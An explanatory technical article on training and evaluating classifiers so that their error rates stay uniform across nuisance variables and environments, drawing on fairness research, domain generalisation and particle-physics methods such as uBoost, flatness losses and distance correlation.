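# Training classifiers to perform uniformly across deployment conditions and nuisance variables

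## What does uniform performance mean?

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into classes, now usually learned by a computer from examples. It performs uniformly when its scores or its error rates stay the same across conditions that should not affect the decision, such as the length of a text, the hospital that produced a scan or the mass of a particle. Particle physicists, fairness researchers and people who study how models handle new data have all worked on training classifiers to do this, but they mostly use different names for it and do not all mean the same thing.

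A filter for harmful text might score each text and block everything above a fixed cut-off, yet wrongly block 2% of harmless short messages and 8% of harmless long documents. This can happen if length raises all scores by the same amount. For example, if the scores of harmless short messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of harmful short messages follow the same distribution with mean 2, and every long document scores 0.65 higher, a cut-off of 2.05 produces these error rates. The same cut-off catches 48% of harmful short messages and 73% of harmful long documents, so people can evade the filter more often by keeping harmful text short. Measuring how well the filter ranks texts of the same kind would miss these differences, because a random harmful text outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, whether both are short or both are long.

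### The vocabulary

Each case has a true label Y, which is 1 for the positive class (here, harmful) and 0 for the negative class. The classifier gives each input X a score s and classifies it as positive if s exceeds a threshold t. The true positive rate, P(s > t | Y = 1), is the share of positive cases that the classifier catches. The false positive rate, P(s > t | Y = 0), is the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake. Physicists use the term selection efficiency for the share of cases of one class that pass the threshold, which for the positive class is the true positive rate. Precision, P(Y = 1 | s > t), is the share of flagged cases that are positive. The base rate, P(Y = 1), is the share of all cases that are positive. AUROC, the 92% above, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be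 high even when a fixed threshold produces different error rates on two kinds of text.

A nuisance variable Z is a quantity that varies between cases and may well correlate with the label, but the classifier's performance should not depend on it. In the example, Z is length. An environment is a set of data collected under one condition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) lists locations, times and measuring circumstances as examples. A set defined by an attribute of the cases themselves is usually called a group.

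Training needs a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk in environment e is the average loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from environment e.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the pooled data, so each environment counts in proportion to its size. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on new images overall, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, so its training accuracy did not reveal the gap.

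### Five meanings of "uniform"

One demand is that the score carry no trace of Z:

P(s | z) = P(s | z′) for every score s and all values z, z′.

Fairness researchers call this independence. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) uses the statistical term pivot, which means a quantity whose distribution does not change with the nuisance. Physicists also call it a flat response. If the response is flat, any threshold passes the same share of cases at every value of Z. *New approaches for boosting to uniformity* (2014) makes this point for data sorted into bins. Equal shares at one threshold do not guarantee a flat response, because the rest of the distribution can still vary with Z. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite number of thresholds is enough to guarantee one when the score can take infinitely many values.

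A flat response is a property of a classifier's scores across values of Z. In the study of how networks learn, a flat minimum is a set of trained weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the loss. Its definition doesn't involve a nuisance variable.

Separation compares like with like, harmless texts with harmless texts and harmful with harmful:

P(s | z, y) = P(s | z′, y) for each label y.

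At any threshold, this gives equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the filter above fails the requirement. The company could fix that filter without retraining by using a threshold of 2.05 for short messages and 2.70 for long documents, but only if it knows Z when it makes each decision. Length is easy to measure, but the nuisance parameters that Louppe and colleagues consider are unknown at test time. Physicists also often need uniformity in just one class. For example, *uBoost* (2013), a method for training sets of decision trees, aims for uniform efficiency on the signal, the kind of event the physicists are looking for.

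Equal risk drops the distributions and compares one number per environment:

R_e(f) = R_e′(f) for all environments e, e′.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) trains for uniform performance by penalising the variance of the risks across training environments. But performance can be uniform on one metric and differ on another. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, had similar accuracy for Black and white defendants. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labelled "high risk" almost twice as often as white defendants, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more often labelled "low risk" (Bechavod and Ligett, *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, 2017).

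Arjovsky and colleagues want something else again, that the same predictor be optimal everywhere. They look for a representation Φ, some transformation of the inputs, and one classifier w on top of it such that

w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e at once.

For common losses, this means that the average of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment. A predictor built on features Φ(X) with this property is an invariant predictor.

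Finally, one can give up on equality and ask for the best worst case:

choose f to minimise max over groups g of R_g(f).

In principle, the maximum should be taken over every environment that could occur, including those in the test data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) acknowledges that this is rarely feasible, so training uses the available environments. Equal risk and worst-group risk differ as criteria when a classifier does well in one group and badly in another. Making the classifier worse in the good group brings the two groups' risks closer together but doesn't lower the risk in the worst group.

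A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues, which predicts a number rather than a class, shows how far these demands can diverge. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, and Y produces an effect X₂. Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. When X₁ is used to predict Y, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments, so the predictor is invariant, but its mean squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Using X₂ itself as the prediction gives an error of exactly 1 in both, so risk is equal and the worst case is far better. This predictor is not invariant, since the best coefficient on X₂ is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other. Anyone who judges by equal risk or worst-group risk on these data will choose X₂ over X₁, although the X₂ predictor fails badly in any new environment where something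 other than Y starts to determine X₂.

### Why the demands collide

A useful score for a two-way label cannot satisfy independence and separation together if base rates differ. Write π_z for the base rate at z. Total probability splits the scores at z by label, and separation lets z drop out of the two score distributions:

P(s | z) = P(s | Y = 1) π_z + P(s | Y = 0) (1 − π_z).

Subtracting the same line for z′ leaves (π_z − π_z′) × [P(s | Y = 1) − P(s | Y = 0)]. Independence requires this to be zero for every s, so either the base rates are equal, or harmful and harmless texts have the same score distribution and the classifier is useless. The fairness textbook chapter *Classification* gives essentially this proof, and Matsui Smola and Smola reach the same result.

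Separation and independence can conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in two environments, where 50% and 10% of texts are harmful. Separation holds because the error rates match, but independence fails because the filter flags 45 of every 100 texts in the first environment and 17 in the second. Only 10 of every 100 texts in the second environment are harmful, so flagging 45 there would mean flagging at least 35 of the 90 harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least about 39%. *Risk Extrapolation* similarly criticizes methods that match the distribution of learned features across environments, because they force the same mix of predictions everywhere even when the mix of labels has changed.

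There is an exception with three or more classes. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, work out the exact condition, which amounts to the groups differing only in ways the classifier doesn't detect. A filter that sorts text into harmless, spam and phishing would meet this condition if it treated spam and phishing alike, and if long and short texts differed only in their proportion of spam to phishing. Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be extremely rare in practice.

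Equal error rates do not give equal precision either. In terms of the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate π,

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)).

For the same filter, the share of flags that are correct is 0.40/0.45, or 89%, at a base rate of 50%, and 0.08/0.17, or 47%, at a base rate of 10%. More than half of the flags in the second environment are therefore false alarms, even though the filter makes each kind of error at the same rate in both. The COMPAS dispute was about this difference between error rates and the reliability of a prediction. Journalists at ProPublica pointed to the unequal false positive rates, while the developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Fairness researchers call the developer's property sufficiency, which means that the share of positives at a given score does not depend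 on the group. It is closely related to the invariant predictor. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, only a perfect score can have both separation and sufficiency.

Someone has to choose which measure to equalize across groups, and the choice depends on whether the difference in base rates is real. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in one sex. A doctor would want the error rates or the precision to match between the sexes, but would have no reason to want equal rates of positive predictions.

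### Why deleting the variable fails

*uBoost* withholds Z from the classifier, but it has to do more because the remaining inputs carry information about Z. For example, a filter might read a text passage by passage and flag it if any passage looks suspicious. Even if the filter isn't given the text's length, its false-alarm rate depends on it. If each harmless passage has an independent 2% chance of triggering the filter, the chance of a false alarm is 2% for a one-passage message and 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, for a four-passage document.

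A classifier can infer Z even if no single input reveals it. *Classification* describes how many features, each only slightly related to a group, can together predict the group accurately. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve whose mean differs between two equally large groups by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that the features are independent within each group. One such feature identifies the group correctly 52% of the time. A hundred together raise this to 69%, and a thousand to 94%. If Z is removed from the inputs, a classifier that benefited from it will use these features instead and can end up computing nearly the same function as before. Researchers have predicted sex from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy, even though the retina is not an obvious clue to sex.

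Deleting every input that correlates with Z produces uniformity, but both physics papers warn that the remaining inputs may not separate the classes well enough to be useful.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

The methods in this field mostly keep the inputs and change the objective of training:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty measures some departure from uniformity, and its weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that departure counts. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. A constant score satisfies independence and separation perfectly, so if λ is too large, training can produce a classifier that is uniform only because it gives every input the same score.

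Bechavod and Ligett start from the most literal objective, the error rate plus the gaps between two groups' false positive rates and false negative rates (the share of positive cases missed), each gap with its own weight. Because error counts change in jumps and give an optimiser no slope to follow, they replace each gap with the difference between the groups' average distances from the decision boundary. This difference is smooth enough to train on, but it is only a proxy, since two groups can have equal averages and still have different shares of cases over the boundary. Louppe and colleagues penalise the classifier for how well a second network can predict Z from its score. Arjovsky and colleagues penalise the distance from optimality in each environment, and *Risk Extrapolation* penalises the variance of the risks across environments. Worst-group training shifts weight among the groups'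 losses instead of adding a term.

Bechavod and Ligett use a toy case to show why one might build uniform performance into training rather than adjust a finished classifier. A group attribute A matches the label 90% of the time, a second feature matches it 80% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. The most accurate classifier uses A alone. It errs in 10% of cases, and its error rates are as unequal as possible because it flags everybody in one group and nobody in the other. If only its yes-or-no answers are available, an adjustment that equalizes error rates can do no better than random guessing. Training with a large enough penalty moves the classifier to the second feature, which gives a 20% error and equal error rates. *Classification* is more favorable to later adjustment, and notes that setting thresholds on the best possible score yields the most accurate classifier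 that satisfies separation. Both claims are right, because a score retains the second feature's contribution and a yes-or-no answer loses it. Later adjustment is therefore a serious alternative wherever the full score and Z are both available when the decision is made.

### How conditions change

Uniformity across the training data matters mainly because deployment will differ from it, and it can differ in several ways.

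Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of label to input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, if users start sending longer documents, and long documents grow from 10% to 50% of all harmless texts, the overall false positive rate of the filter in the opening example rises from 2.6% to 5%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed. For example, harmful texts might become rarer but look the same as before. True and false positive rates stay the same because both are conditioned on the label, but precision changes. A drop in the base rate from 50% to 10% would cause the fall in precision from 89% to 47% computed above.

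The correlation between Z and Y can also change. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs in which cows appear on green pasture 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, while camels mostly appear in deserts. A network trained on the pooled pictures can do well by classifying the landscape, but then fails on a cow on a beach. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but may weaken or reverse later.

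Separation offers some protection here. The scores within one class are a mixture over the values of Z,

P(s | y) = Σ_z P(s | z, y) P(z | y),

and if P(s | z, y) is the same at every z, the mixing proportions drop out. The correlation between Z and Y can then change as it likes without moving the overall error rates. Independence gives no such guarantee, because scores that match overall can still differ within each class. The protection also lasts only as long as P(s | z, y) itself stays what it was in training, and a penalty computed on the training data cannot make sure of that.

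## How is uniformity measured?

The most direct way to measure uniformity is to apply the same threshold to every group and compare error rates on labelled test data. For the filter in the opening example, the false positive rate differs by 6 points between long and short texts, and the true positive rate differs by 25 points. With more than two groups, people often report the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Worst-group accuracy, such as the 60.0% on Waterbirds, is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, rather than a difference between groups.

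Physicists often want uniformity over a continuous variable such as mass, so they cut its range into bins and treat each bin as a group. *New approaches for boosting to uniformity* summarises the bins by the weighted standard deviation of their efficiencies, or SDE:

SDE = √( Σ_b w_b (eff_b − eff)² )

Here eff_b is the share of cases in bin b that pass the threshold, eff is the share of all cases that pass, and w_b is the bin's share of all cases. The calculation covers one class at a time, usually the signal. If 60% of cases pass in one bin and 40% pass in another of equal size, the overall efficiency is 50% and each bin is 10 points away from it, so the SDE is 10 points.

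The weights keep a nearly empty bin from dominating the result, but they also make failures in rare conditions hard to see. Long harmless texts trigger the filter's false alarms four times as often as short ones, but the SDE is 3 points if half of the harmless texts are long and only 1.8 points if a tenth are.

### Over all thresholds

One can average SDE² over several thresholds, or compare the score distributions directly. Let F_b(s) be the share of cases in bin b that score s or less, and F(s) the same share for all cases. The Cramér–von Mises distance is

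CvM = Σ_b w_b ∫ (F_b(s) − F(s))² dF(s).

The Cramér–von Mises measure compares the cumulative distribution of scores in each bin with the cumulative distribution for all cases. It averages the squared difference between the two curves over the scores that cases receive and over the bins, so it is zero if every bin has the same score distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance uses only the largest difference between the curves, which makes it too sensitive to local irregularities, according to *New approaches*.

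The Theil index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, works with ratios:

Theil = Σ_b w_b (eff_b/eff) ln(eff_b/eff).

The Theil index penalises narrow peaks in efficiency more than narrow pits. Suppose a threshold passes 10% of cases overall, with 37% passing in one of ten equal bins and 7% in each of the others. Flipping all the scores turns this peak into a pit, with 63% passing in the one bin and 93% in each of the others. The SDE is 9 points both times, but the Theil index is 0.26 for the peak and 0.006 for the pit. *New approaches* found the same asymmetry in simulated scores. The asymmetry suits a search for new particles, because a narrow peak in the share of background that passes can look like a signal. It comes from strict thresholds, where the share passing in one bin can be several times the average. When half of all cases pass, a pit can have a slightly higher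 Theil index than a peak of the same size. On the paper's simulated particle decays, the choice among the three measures made no significant difference.

*New approaches* asks four things of a uniformity measure:

- It should not depend strongly on the number of test cases.
- Multiplying the weights of all cases by a constant should not change it.
- It should depend only on the order of the scores, since the order decides which cases pass. The correlation between score and mass fails this requirement.
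- It should be stable when the user changes its settings, such as the number of bins.

SDE meets the first and last requirements only in large samples. A perfectly flat classifier that passes 80% of 5,000 events will typically have an SDE of about 1.7 points with ten equal bins and 5.6 points with a hundred, by chance. Binning several nuisance variables together requires many bins, and some will be almost empty. The paper therefore also defines versions that replace each bin with a case's k nearest neighbours.

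### The pair used in jet tagging

Jet tagging means identifying the kind of particle that produced a jet, which is a narrow spray of particles in a detector. In *DisCo Fever*, Kasieczka and Shih (2020) separated jets produced by W bosons from a background of ordinary jets. They reported two numbers for each classifier, both at the threshold that passes half of the W jets. R50 is the inverse of the false positive rate at that threshold, so an R50 of 50 means that one background jet in 50 passes. 1/JSD50 is higher when the selection distorts the background's mass distribution less.

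JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the histogram of masses for all background jets and Q the histogram for those that pass, then

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy in bits. The JSD is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, so a higher 1/JSD50 is better. Two equal bins that pass 60% and 40% of the background give a JSD of 0.0073 and a 1/JSD of 137. Bins that pass 6% and 4% give the same values, because only the ratio matters, although the SDE falls from 10 points to 1.

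The size of the test sample limits how high 1/JSD50 can go. If 10,000 background jets pass and the selection has no effect on mass, random variation across 50 well-filled bins still produces a JSD of about 0.0009, or a 1/JSD of about 1,100. Kasieczka and Shih used 770,000 background jets for testing to keep this error small.

### Equal rankings, unequal errors

As the filter showed, a classifier can have the same AUROC in every group and still make unequal errors at a shared threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports this pattern in detectors that use a language model's internal activations to recognise compliance with a request. When detectors trained in each of 20 domains were tested in the other 19, average AUROC hardly fell, from 0.952 in the training domain to 0.943 in the others. But a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in the training domain gave a median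 rate of 7% in the others, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. *REDE* (2026) reports the same failure in gene-expression tests for three cancers. Scores shifted between cohorts, which preserved the ranking of tumour and non-tumour samples but moved both across the fixed threshold.

Comparing scores across groups solves this without choosing a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) computes one AUROC from a group's negatives and the positives outside it, and another from the group's positives and the negatives outside it. In the filter example, a harmful short message outscores a harmless long document 83% of the time, while a harmful long document outscores a harmless short message 97% of the time. The difference shows the shift.

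### Noise in small groups

An error rate p measured on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A false positive rate of 2% on 200 harmless texts means four false alarms, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, half the estimate itself. If 20 such groups all have a true rate of exactly 2%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show 4% or more, so someone who looks only at the worst group will probably see a problem that doesn't exist.

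Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common summaries of group differences all have this flaw, including the gap between the highest and lowest group, the largest deviation from the average and the variance between groups. For the variance they derived the size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups.

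In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 cases all had a true accuracy of 80%. Sampling error alone would give the observed accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. This error also makes comparisons between nuisance variables unfair. A model can appear less uniform across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because the language groups are smaller.

The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the average squared standard error from the observed variance. Confidence intervals need a second correction, because the usual bootstrap redraws cases from each group at random and recomputes the measure, which adds another round of sampling noise to the noise already in the data. When all groups performed equally, Lum and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals never contained the true variance, even after they subtracted the noise once. Subtracting the noise from both rounds raised coverage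 to over 99% in that case, and to 93–95% when performance differed between groups.

A classifier trained on census records predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Uncorrected intervals indicated that its true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero, so it was unclear whether there was a difference. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

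The formula for the standard error also assumes that cases are independent, but scans of the same patient are not. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared standard errors from resampling whole patients with those calculated from image counts, across 416 chest X-ray models. Resampling by patient increased the standard error by a median factor of 1.15 for AUROC, 1.44 for the true positive rate and 2.14 for the false positive rate. Group AUROCs are also noisy, and the paper uses A(1 − A)/min(n₊, n₋) as an upper bound on their variance, where A is the AUROC and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With an AUROC of 0.92 and 50 positives, the standard error could be as high as 3.8 points, even with thousands of negatives. The paper collected 22 published studies, and only nine gave enough figures to compare groups this way.

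### Checking a penalised classifier

A measure is a weaker check once training has optimised it. The flatness loss that *New approaches* trains on has almost the same formula as the Cramér–von Mises distance. A low distance on new data from the same source therefore shows that training worked for the chosen variable, but gives little evidence about anything else.

A penalty on linear correlation may also miss some kinds of dependence. Kasieczka and Shih point out that two variables can have zero linear correlation and still depend on each other. For example, the penalty might not detect that a classifier gives high scores to both light and heavy jets and low scores to those in between.

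One safeguard is to measure uniformity over variables that the penalty did not cover. A filter trained to perform uniformly across lengths might still raise more false alarms in one language or on one topic. Another safeguard is to train a new model to predict Z from the finished classifier's scores. If it beats guessing on new cases, the scores still carry information about Z. When the goal is separation, this test should be run separately on positives and negatives, because any useful score will help predict Z in the combined data if Z correlates with the label. If the new model does no better than guessing, that is weaker evidence that the scores are independent of Z, since the model may have had too little data or been too simple to find the dependence.

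### Testing on an environment left out of training

A classifier can score well on all these measures just because its test cases come from the same environments as its training cases. Leave-one-environment-out testing removes that advantage. The tester sets one environment aside, trains the classifier on the others, measures its performance on the one set aside, and repeats this for each environment.

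*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests probes that detect malicious prompts, using 17 datasets as environments. Ordinary cross-validation, which draws training and test cases from the same datasets, gave an AUROC of 0.996, but testing on held-out datasets gave 0.912. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. The gap also appeared in datasets that mixed malicious and benign prompts. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the false positive rate on held-out benign data ranged from 0.4% on a set of general questions and instructions to 17.4% on Enron emails.

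Leave-one-out testing is harder when the environments differ more, and Fomin warns that it understates the problem if the datasets were built in similar ways. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) examined methods for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct, scoring them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out testing by itself would have made one method, which combines a probe with the probability the model assigned to its answer, look robust. On short answers, this method scored 0.58 after training on data from the same source and 0.59 in leave-one-out testing, where the training data still included similar tasks. It scored 0.22 when trained only on different tasks.

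### Choosing the penalty weight

Choosing the value of λ that works best in the test environment makes the final score too optimistic about environments that nobody has seen. Suppose that long texts are usually harmful in the training data but usually harmless in the test environment. Someone who tried 20 values of λ in the test environment would find that a heavy penalty on length works best, which nobody could have learned from the training data. Chance inflates the score further. Among 20 equally good settings, each measured independently with a standard error of 1 point, the best will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average.

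Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose such settings. One option is to use validation data pooled from the training environments, which assumes that the test environment will be similar. The spurious correlation still holds in those data, so this option tends to favour a small λ. Another is to run leave-one-out tests among the training environments, which assumes that training and test environments come from a common population. A third is to select on the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as a valid benchmark. The choice matters a good deal in practice. On one set of coloured digits, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 51.8%, 36.3% or 70.2%, depending on which option was used.

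The leak is often smaller than that. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy rose when they selected models using the test environment instead of training data. Across four sets of test environments from two image collections, the gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points. When they had to choose the same settings for three test environments at once, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%. They also warn that information can leak in earlier, if researchers use test results to narrow the range of settings they search or start from a network pretrained on labelled images that resemble the test environment.

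It is cleaner to choose λ on one environment and reserve another for the final test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this. In its experiments with artificial spurious correlations, it sets the correlation in the validation environment to a value between those used in the training and test environments. Finding such an environment in practice requires some knowledge of how deployment will differ from training. The decision threshold should not be reset on the test environment either, because doing so can hide a shift in scores that would cause errors in deployment.

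## How do penalties flatten a classifier's scores over a recorded variable?

When a particle decays into three others, physicists can plot each decay as a point on a two-dimensional map called a Dalitz plot. The coordinates are the squared masses of two pairs of the decay products. Short-lived intermediate particles leave traces mostly near the edges of the map, and physicists make the measurement by fitting a model to the pattern of points.

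Before the fit, a classifier has to separate real decays (the signal) from chance combinations of unrelated particles (the background). If it keeps 80% of the real decays in the centre of the map and 40% near the corners, an intermediate particle that shows up in the corners will look half as common, relative to the centre, as it really is. Physicists can correct for this with simulations, but the correction adds uncertainty, so a uniform selection efficiency matters more to them here than the best overall accuracy.

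According to *uBoost*, ordinary training produces uneven efficiency because background events are concentrated in some parts of the map, where stricter selection improves the classifier's performance, and because the inputs separate signal from background better in some places than in others. The resulting selection is the best one for the training objective, so physicists have to change the objective to make the efficiency even.

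### Reweighting events during training

A decision tree classifies an event through a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs. Boosting trains many trees one after another and gives more weight to events that the earlier trees got wrong. AdaBoost, a standard version, adjusts the weights only for errors. uBoost also multiplies the weight of each signal event by

u = exp(β(ε̄ − ε)),

where ε̄ is the target efficiency for the whole map and ε is the local efficiency, the share of the event's 100 nearest neighbours on the map that currently pass. The algorithm recomputes β for every tree from the average size of the deviations. If that average is 0.1, β is 2.2. With a target of 70%, the factor is then 1.55 where only 50% of the neighbours pass and 0.64 where 90% do, so the next tree concentrates on the neglected regions.

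Local efficiency depends on the threshold, so uBoost trains a separate series of trees for each target efficiency, usually 100 series in steps of 1%. An event's final score is the share of these 100 classifiers that it passes. Each series took about 25% longer to train than AdaBoost, so training all 100 took 125 times as long. With 25,000 signal and 25,000 background events, training took several minutes instead of a few seconds. Classification slowed from about 20,000 events per second to 250.

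In a simulated decay, AdaBoost's efficiency was much lower in the corners than in the centre when 70% of the signal passed overall. uBoost removed most of the difference but performed slightly worse overall. That simulation had one input that worked best in the centre. When Stevens and Williams, who developed uBoost, spread the background evenly and added another input that worked best in the corners, uBoost performed almost as well overall as AdaBoost because it could balance the two opposite biases.

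They also tried dividing the map into 100 bins, training one classifier per bin and setting each threshold to give the same efficiency. This rejected background about as well as uBoost. But the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of nuisance variables, and every bin needs enough events to train on.

### A loss for flatness

*New approaches for boosting to uniformity* needs only one series of trees, because it puts uniformity into the loss itself. Its flatness loss is

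L_flat = Σ_b w_b ∫ (F_b(s) − F(s))² ds,

where F_b and F are again the cumulative score curves of bin b and of all cases, and w_b is the bin's weight. Only cases of the class that should be uniform count. The formula differs from the Cramér–von Mises distance only in integrating over the score scale rather than over the scores that cases receive.

In an example with two equal bins, bin A contains events with scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and bin B contains events with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. For s between 0.2 and 0.4, half of A's events but a quarter of all events have scores at or below s, so the curves differ by 0.25. They differ by 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, and by 0.25 between 0.6 and 0.8. Squaring each difference, multiplying by the width of its interval and adding the results gives 0.0125 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.075. The result for bin B is the same, so the loss is 0.075. The loss would be 0 if both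 bins had the same scores.

An alternative penalty is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the curves. *New approaches* rejected it because events that score above the point of largest difference have no gradient, which makes training unstable. In the example, raising the score of 0.4 to 0.5 brings the bins closer together and lowers the flatness loss from 0.075 to 0.056, but the largest difference is still 0.5, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov penalty doesn't change.

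To train on the flatness loss, one needs its slope with respect to a single score s_k. Raising s_k lowers F_b at that point by 1/n_b, where n_b is the number of cases in the bin, and lowers F by 1/n, where n is the number in all bins. In symbols,

∂F_b/∂s_k = −δ(s − s_k)/n_b and ∂F/∂s_k = −δ(s − s_k)/n,

where δ is a spike of area 1. When these go into the derivative of the loss, the terms from F cancel, because the weighted average of all the F_b is F. Since w_b = n_b/n, what remains is

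−∂L_flat/∂s_k = (2/n) [F_b(s_k) − F(s_k)].

The left side is the direction in which training moves the score. If too many cases in a bin have low scores, F_b is above F and training raises those scores. For the event at 0.4, counting an event as half below its own score, F_A is 0.75 and F is 0.375. The formula gives a slope of 0.1875, which matches the 0.01875 drop in the loss when the score rises by 0.1.

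The formula printed in *New approaches* has a minus sign on the right, which would drive the bins apart. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's experiments produced uniform classifiers. Rogozhnikov, the paper's first author, uses the plus sign in *Source code for hep_ml.losses*, which computes the difference as the event's position within its bin minus its position among all events. Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition*, derive the gradient of a closely related loss, and its sign also agrees with the derivation above.

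The flatness loss ignores accuracy, so training combines it with a classification loss:

L = L_flat + α L_ada,

where L_ada is the exponential loss Σ exp(−γs), with γ = 1 for signal and −1 for background. Here the weight α sits on the classification loss, so a smaller α means more uniformity, the reverse of the penalty weight λ. The software does it the other way round. In hep_ml's *Losses for Gradient Boosting*, the documentation of the library, the coefficient multiplies the flatness loss and is 3 by default. The two terms can also pull in opposite directions on one event. Flatness may require a lower score for a signal event in a region where efficiency is too high, and the library allows this unless the user switches it off.

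### The Dalitz-plot test

*New approaches* compared the algorithms on simulated decays of the D_s meson into three pions in the LHCb detector at CERN. With the threshold set to pass half of the signal, AdaBoost had much lower efficiency near the corners. uBoost and the binned and nearest-neighbour versions of the flatness loss had efficiencies statistically consistent with uniform. The flatness versions used α = 0.02.

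Two simpler algorithms did not reach uniformity. Both use the average score of an event's nearest neighbours of the same class, so that badly classified regions affect training more than isolated errors do. Modifying AdaBoost's weights with this rule barely improved on AdaBoost, probably because the rule does not take into account the efficiency elsewhere on the map. Using the same rule in the loss of a gradient-boosted classifier, in which each new tree follows the slope of the loss, overcompensated and raised the efficiency at the corners above the rest. The paper suggests that this algorithm needs a limit on its updates or a rule for stopping early.

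Raising α brought the flatness classifier's overall performance closer to AdaBoost's but made its efficiency less uniform. At α = 0.02, the loss in performance was modest. Training took at most about twice as long as AdaBoost, compared with 125 times as long for uBoost in the earlier study. The flatness loss therefore seems better than uBoost for trees, especially if uniformity has to extend beyond the training range, where uBoost did worse in a separate experiment.

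The method still requires bins or neighbourhoods. The library's default of 10 bins per variable gives 100 bins for two variables and 10,000 for four. Nearest neighbours avoid empty bins, but they average over larger regions as the number of variables grows. Kitouni and colleagues point out that the method is also weak when cases are spread very unevenly over the bins. Each bin is weighted by the number of cases in it, so scores can stay uneven over a rare range of masses while adding little to the penalty. Their own penalty, moment decomposition, does better in this situation.

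### Distance correlation

Kasieczka and Shih wanted a penalty that works on a continuous variable without bins. They chose distance correlation, which compares pairs of cases. Let X be the nuisance variable and Y the classifier's score, and let primes mark independent draws from the same data. The distance covariance is

dCov²(X, Y) = ⟨|X − X′| |Y − Y′|⟩ + ⟨|X − X′|⟩ ⟨|Y − Y′|⟩ − 2⟨|X − X′| |Y − Y″|⟩,

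where ⟨ ⟩ means an average. Dividing by the same quantity for each variable with itself gives a number between 0 and 1:

dCorr²(X, Y) = dCov²(X, Y) / (dCov(X, X) dCov(Y, Y)).

The total loss is the classification loss plus λ dCorr². For jets, the penalty was computed on background jets only, because the selection must not distort the background's mass distribution.

Linear correlation can miss a dependence between score and mass that distance correlation (dCorr) detects. For three jets with masses of 60, 80 and 100 GeV and scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the linear correlation is exactly zero, while dCorr² is 0.32.

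Distance correlation detects such patterns because it compares characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable X is the average of e^{itX} at each frequency t, and it determines the distribution of X completely. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones. Distance covariance, the unnormalized form of distance correlation, adds up the squared differences between the joint function and that product over all frequencies, with positive weights, so with unlimited data it is zero only if the variables are independent.

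Halving all four scores in the earlier two-bin example would halve the flatness loss, even though each bin would pass the same share of events at a threshold half as high. During training, the classification loss has to counteract this shrinking. Distance correlation doesn't change when all scores shrink by the same factor, because it divides by the variables' own spread.

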